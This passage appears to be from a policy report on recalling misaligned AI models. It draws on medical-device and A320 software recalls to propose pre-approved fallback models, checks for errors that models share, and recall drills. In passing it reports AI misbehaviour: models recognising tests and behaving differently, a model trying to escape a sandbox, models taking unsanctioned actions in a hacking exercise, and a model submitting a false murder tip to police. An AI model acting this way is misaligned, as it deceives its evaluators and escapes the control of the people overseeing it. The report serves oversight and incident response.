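In European medical device law, a "field safety corrective action" is a step that a maker takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident, and it can be a software update. The maker informs users in a field safety notice, which is roughly equivalent to the US recall letter. In European law, "recall" means only getting a device back from its user, so Tandem's app update would have been a corrective action but not a recall.

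This difference makes international counts hard to compare. A search for "recalls" could include a software update in the United States and leave out the same update in Europe. Ren and colleagues had to collect notices from national regulators' websites because there was no single source. They found 686 relevant notices. After they removed duplicates, 179 remained, and these concerned 39 of the 903 devices. A developer that needs to correct an AI product in Europe should expect to deal with several authorities too.

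### Devices built on language models

It is unclear how many cleared devices contain a large language model. The FDA said in 2025 that it would look for a way to mark such devices on its public list. The agency had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers discussed the subject in November 2025. The 1,357 cleared devices are mostly radiology products, so their recall history provides little evidence about chatbots that answer patients' questions.

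Many medical uses of language models also fall outside the device rules. A 2016 law excludes purely administrative software from the definition of a device. It also excludes some software that advises doctors, as long as the software does not analyze medical images and doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. A model that drafts visit notes could add a false drug allergy to thousands of patient records, and its vendor might have no duty to report a recall to the FDA.

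If a cleared device contains a general-purpose model, the device maker is responsible for the whole product. The model's developer may not count as a device manufacturer, because the legal definition covers makers of components only if the components are themselves devices. A developer that discovered misalignment might therefore have no duty under the recall rules to tell the device maker. The device maker could require such a warning, and advance notice of any change to the model, in its contract with the developer.

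Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, any medical device that depended on it would have lost access the day Anthropic suspended it, and the device's maker would probably have needed a new application before using a different model.

### What could work for general-purpose models

Governments could easily adopt the device rules' customer list requirement for AI models. A developer could keep a record of every organization that holds its weights or pays for access, and which version each one uses. Indirect customers would be harder to find, such as hospitals that buy a records system without knowing whose model is inside. The FDA's rule that each recipient passes on a recall notice would help, but it would not work for openly released weights, because nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded them.

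Officials could also usefully assign the three hazard classes to each use of a model. A tendency to invent facts might be a Class I hazard in a system that recommends drug doses but Class III in one that suggests titles for internal newsletters. If the whole model had a single class, either the newsletter's users would have to overreact or the drug-dosing system's users would do too little. But if the fault is misalignment, an apparently harmless use may become dangerous when the model has access to other systems.

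Effectiveness checks would transfer almost unchanged. An agency could require proof from every site for the most dangerous faults and from a sample of sites for minor ones. Like the FDA, it could also ask for status reports on a fixed schedule, with separate counts of sites notified, sites that replied and copies corrected.

A change control plan is much harder to adapt to a general-purpose model. The stroke device only detects strokes, and doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had one. A general-purpose model may write code in one office and summarize intelligence in another, so no single score shows whether a repair worked. An agency could write a plan for one narrow task, such as translating documents, and set a minimum accuracy. The same approach would be unreliable for misalignment because a language model, unlike a stroke detector, may recognize that it is being tested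 and behave differently.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that would expire unless the company supplied new clinical evidence. Government authorizations often expire already, but their renewal concerns security more than how the system behaves. An official could combine the two ideas by approving a language model for a short period and requiring evidence from actual use before renewal. This would give the operator a regular reason to look for faults, although a developer that releases a new model every few months might replace the approved one before its first renewal.

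## Keeping an approved fallback model ready

Faster approval shortens the wait for a repaired model, but users still lose service or keep using the faulty one while they wait. A fallback model can take over almost at once because an official has already approved it and staff have installed it.

The Pentagon had no approved fallback model when it began removing Claude. In September 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael said one of its mistakes was that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", Vincent reported. He was worried that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors, but relying on one model is also a problem in a recall. The department has since added other vendors' models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. These models could serve as fallbacks for one another only if each can already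 do the others' work.

### Who has proposed fallbacks

O'Brien and colleagues make the most direct published proposal: developers and safety-critical customers should agree in their contracts on what the customer will use if the developer restricts or shuts down a model. The options are an earlier version, software without AI, or human operators. After a shutdown, the developer would contact these customers first. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

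NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI suggests that organizations test their fallback technology, which may include manual processing. It also suggests keeping redundant copies of model weights and regularly rehearsing incident plans for other companies' models. These suggestions are voluntary and set no minimum standard.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) covers British financial firms, which must already show that important services can survive a disruption. Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the model disappeared. The firm might switch to another model, fall back on a reduced or manual service, or lose the service. Shelby's main warning is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". For example, a bank might replace its rule-based software for monitoring payments with an AI model and retire the old rules. Its continuity plan could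 still list the rules as a fallback, but nobody could run them.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the government own the software that selects a model, records its work and controls rollback, so that the model itself can be replaced. Wei and Shu would ask whether a military system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their proposal is conceptual, without experimental support, and concerns suppliers' power over the military, but the same question is useful when a model is recalled for misalignment.

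Two technical papers give more detail on choosing substitutes. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends picking the next-best model from a different provider, measuring how much capability the firm would lose, and reviewing the arrangement separately before using it. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a main model with three fallback steps, including models trained in advance to work without a data source that might fail and, as a last resort, a simple model inside the main software. Both papers are about outages, in which the main model is unavailable but not suspect.

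None of these proposals describes a second model that an authorizing official has approved in advance for the same classified work, with a named person who may switch to it. That arrangement is an inference from the proposals and from how authorizations work. The closest precedent comes from aviation.

### How airlines went back to older A320 software

In autumn 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost altitude. The incident was probably on a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on October 30, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. Airbus's preliminary assessment was that version L104 of a flight-control computer might have contributed. In the worst case, the same malfunction could have put more stress on an aircraft than its structure could bear.

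On November 28 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace L104 with the earlier L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception was up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. EASA later restated these requirements in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026).

Airbus (2025) said that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that by December 1 fewer than 100 still needed the change. AeroMorning reported that the change took about three hours per aircraft. Mechanics could load the earlier software onto some aircraft but had to replace the computers on others, which ch-aviation understood to be the older aircraft.

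The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own order the same day. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which about 550 might have needed the change, at an estimated labor cost of $255 each. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger and mostly just required airlines to comply with EASA's order, accepting EASA's work faster than authorizing officials usually accept one another's.

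If the October 30 date is right, it took 29 days to investigate the fault and issue the order. Removing the faulty version and returning nearly the whole fleet to service then took about three days. Installing L103+ did both in one step, because the order that banned L104 also named L103+ as an approved replacement. EASA did not formally widen its list of acceptable replacements until July 2026, months after the aircraft had resumed flying.

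Reverting to the previous version is a less reliable fix for an AI model than for flight software. Engineers can compare two versions of flight software and see what changed, so if an update introduced a fault, removing the update should fix it. Two versions of a language model may share most of their training data and methods, and the developer may not know when a fault appeared, so the older version may have it too. Anthropic never found a definitive cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and in one test its older model Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape a sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did.

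The flight computer's job had also stayed the same, whereas an agency may have given its model new tools and data since last using the earlier version. A model may also be able to recognize a test and behave differently during it, which a flight computer can't do.

### Comparing four fallbacks

The estimates below assume that staff have already installed and tested the fallback and that it has any approval it needs.

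| Fallback | Time to start | Lost capability | Cost of upkeep | Chance that it shares the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Minutes to a day | Usually small | Low | High, unless tests show otherwise |
| Smaller model from the same developer | Minutes to a day | Moderate, mostly on long or difficult tasks | Low | Moderate to high |
| Another vendor's model | About a day | Small on some tasks, large on others | High | Lower, but not negligible |
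| Manual or conventional procedure | Minutes for software, hours or days for people | Large | High if people keep practicing | Very low |

The previous version is the easiest fallback to keep because its prompts and tools already exist and users remember how it behaves. OpenAI needed only about a day to return to an earlier GPT-4o. The previous version is a good first choice when the developer can show that the latest update introduced the fault.

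A smaller model needs fewer chips, so an agency could keep one running all the time and switch to it within minutes. But developers often train small models with the same methods as their large ones, or on the large models' answers, and either practice could give the small model the same fault. A small model can also cause problems of its own. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

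A model from another vendor is the most expensive AI option to keep ready, because the agency has to pay a second supplier, maintain a second set of prompts and test everything twice. In return, the agency gets a model with a different training history and can keep working if the first vendor withdraws altogether.

People and conventional software are the least likely to share a misaligned model's fault, though software is a less safe fallback if the recalled model wrote part of it. An office that falls back on people needs enough of them to handle the work, and people lose skills they don't use. An office that once had twenty analysts sorting reports and now has three could keep up with only the most urgent reports.

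An agency can choose different fallbacks for different tasks. It could use another vendor's model for intelligence summaries and a fixed checklist for approving access requests, since a slow decision about access does less harm than a bad one.

### How often models share faults

Changing vendors only slightly reduces the overlap in models' mistakes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means that two models fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. On a mixed set of questions, the average was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

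In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal states. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

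The reason is that the overlap depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If the first model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the first model and its fallback each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the fallback repeats about 42% of the first model's errors. At 0.26, it repeats about 33%. A fallback that wrongly accepts only 5% of false claims would repeat about 29% even at the higher correlation. A more accurate fallback can therefore be a better choice than one from a more distant model family.

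However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of the errors they still make. Models from different vendors can also share errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. An agency should therefore ask each vendor whether its model was built on another company's model or trained on its output.

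Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether 15 models could correct one another by voting. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

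An agency can check whether two models share errors before it chooses a fallback, even if it has no answer key for its classified material. The method that Gorbett and colleagues used gives each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The check misses shared errors in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

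Another method compares how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran pairs of models' answers through a file-compression program. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share a lot of structure. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that models with less similar answers were somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. When groups of five models chosen for having less similar answers decided by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' text.

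All of these studies measured mistakes, mostly on questions with a known answer. There is much less evidence about shared misalignment, and it is not reassuring. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models in its hacking exercise, and that models from two competing developers, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took unsanctioned actions. Developers may independently cause similar faults if they all reward models for finishing difficult tasks.

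Test results for the fault are a better guide to choosing a fallback than the vendor's name. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often shared the fault found in Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. On those results, an agency replacing Mythos 5 would have done better to stay with Anthropic. But Opus 5.5 may have detected the test, so the agency would still want a second fallback from another vendor.

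### What makes a fallback usable

A fallback needs approval for the same mission and the same data as the main model. A model approved only for unclassified documents can't take over on a secret network. The simplest arrangement is to put both models in one system's authorization file, with test results for each and the conditions for switching. The authorizing official accepts the fallback's risk in advance, so a switch stays within the existing approval. A medical device maker might name a standby model in its predetermined change control plan.

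On an air-gapped network, the fallback model's weights must already be in place, along with enough computing capacity to run them. An agency can't quickly rent extra chips there, but stopping the recalled model frees the chips it was using. Staff should check beforehand that the fallback runs on those chips at full load. A hosted fallback could run short of capacity if every customer of the recalled model looks for a substitute at once. An agency that needs guaranteed access would have to reserve capacity in its contract.

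Prompts and tools take more work to prepare. When the Pentagon tested replacements for Claude, the models answered the same prompts differently, so a fallback needs its own tested versions of the important prompts. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into a common format before other software uses it, which would leave less to rebuild. If the model runs agents, the fallback should start with an empty memory, because the recalled model may have left misleading notes in the old one.

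Users also need practice with the fallback. Lauren Kahn warned that if Claude were replaced, people would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones, and her warning applies to any fallback. According to Scientific American, the most exposed users are those who had built the most customized workflows around Claude. They may also be the people colleagues ask for help. An agency could have everyone do some real work on the fallback each month and give them a short list of its common mistakes.

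A fallback model can become outdated without anyone noticing, because nobody depends on it. The agency might change a database or a tool and update the main model's prompts to match, but forget to update the fallback's. Staff should retest the fallback after each such change. When a recall notice arrives, they should also run the notice's test case on the fallback before switching to it.

Finally, a named person must be able to order the switch at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model starts hijacking users' requests while the company's executives are asleep. The leader of the security team checks the response plan and shuts the model down without waking them. A government office could give a duty officer and a deputy the same authority, with written conditions for using it. The authorizing official would still accept the risk, but would do so before the emergency.

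More people could be allowed to stop the main model if a fallback is ready. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to halt the production line. With a fallback, an office might have to use a weaker model for a day after a false alarm, when it could otherwise have no model at all. Switching back to the main model should need more senior approval, because somebody has to establish that the alarm was false.

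### An invented example of the days saved

If an agency withdraws its model and has no approved fallback, it loses service until a repaired model is authorized. That would take 210 days at the average approval time that a federal official gave.

Now suppose the agency has a fallback that takes a day to start, and let *p* be the chance that the fallback shares the fault. If it doesn't, the agency loses one day. If it does, the agency also stops the fallback and waits the full 210 days, losing 211 in total. The expected loss is therefore 1 + 210*p* days.

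| Arrangement | Chance of a shared fault | Expected days lost |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | None | 210 |
| Previous version | 0.3 | 64 |
| Another vendor's model | 0.05 | 11.5 |
| Previous version, then the other vendor's model | 0.3, then 0.05 | 4.5 |
| The same, if the two fallbacks tend to fail together | 0.3, then 0.1 | 7.6 |

The averages combine very different outcomes. With the other vendor's model, the agency has a 95% chance of losing one day of service and a 5% chance of losing 211 days, so it still needs a manual procedure for its most urgent work. The calculation also assumes that someone discovers a shared fault on the first day. If nobody does, the agency loses no further service but spends months using a second faulty model.

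A fallback can also change whether the main model should be switched off. In the earlier example, keeping the faulty model for 210 days caused 42 serious incidents, half the harm of having no model at all. At 0.4 comparable harms for each day of lost service, immediate withdrawal would cause only about 4.6 with the other vendor's model ready, or about 26 with the previous version. These figures leave out harm from the fallback's own mistakes, but they suggest that even an imperfect fallback can make prompt withdrawal the better choice.

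#### Upkeep and security

The agency pays for a fallback every year but may never need it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a recall in any year. The other vendor's model saves 198.5 days per recall, so it would save about 20 days a year on average. The previous version would save about 15. For each fallback, the agency should be willing to spend up to the value of the days of service it would save per year. An office that uses its model only to draft internal newsletters might reasonably decide that neither is worth the money.

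A fallback model also adds security risk, because it brings another weights file to protect, often another supplier, and more software that an attacker could exploit. If this added a 1% yearly chance of a breach as harmful as 500 days without service, it would cancel five of the 20 days saved. Staff can reduce the risk by keeping the fallback's accounts disabled until the switch, but they must then test that they can enable the accounts quickly.

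An attacker might also try to force the agency onto the weaker model. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) examines systems that hand a task to a fallback when the main model abstains. If the main model's usefulness is 1 and the fallback's is 0.6, sending a tenth of tasks to the fallback gives an average of 0.96. An attacker who could raise that share to half would reduce the average to 0.8. The risk of such an attack is a reason to have a person confirm a full switch to the fallback, unless the main model is doing damage so quickly that waiting would be worse.

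### Running a recall drill

A drill shows whether staff can switch to the fallback model. The agency could send its sites a practice recall notice naming the model they use, and have each site complete the whole procedure. The notice should be clearly labeled as an exercise so that nobody deletes anything or alerts the public. For the first drill, staff might switch one office during a quiet week. Later drills could involve every site, begin on a weekend, or assume that the duty officer is unreachable.

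To test detection, the organizers can add a harmless record of behavior the monitoring should catch, such as a fake attempt to open a forbidden file. They should then time each of the five intervals.

| Interval | Start the clock when | Stop the clock when | A long time may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The planted record enters the logs | Someone reports it | Monitoring misses it, or nobody reads the alerts |
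| Notice | The practice notice goes out | The last site confirms receipt | The contact list is out of date |
| Decision | The duty officer has the notice | The officer orders the switch | The conditions for switching are unclear |
| Switch-off | The order goes out | No known address for the main model answers | Staff have missed a copy or a direct connection |
| Restoration | The main model stops | Users complete a set of normal tasks on the fallback | Prompts, tools or computing capacity aren't ready |

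The organizers should record when the fallback first completes a real task, when it can handle the normal workload, and which tasks it can't do at all. They shouldn't count service as restored when the fallback gives its first answer, because a model can reply to a test message within minutes and still fail when a thousand people log in or when it needs a database it has no permission to read.

They should also test for the problem Kahn described. One way is to add a few known errors typical of the fallback to the practice tasks and count how many the users catch. If users usually catch nine out of ten of the main model's errors but only five out of ten of the fallback's, they need more practice with the fallback, even if the switch was quick.

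At least one drill should assume that the fallback has the same fault as the main model. The office would then use its manual procedure for a day, which would show whether enough people still know how to do the work. Drills should also include switching back to the main model, since staff could lose work done on the fallback if the two systems store it differently.

The drill results should give the slowest site's time as well as the average. If nineteen sites switch in two hours and the twentieth takes nine days, the average is about 13 hours, but a faulty model could keep running at that site for more than a week. The authorizing official could require a successful drill within the past year as a condition of the main model's approval, which would give the office a reason to keep the fallback working.
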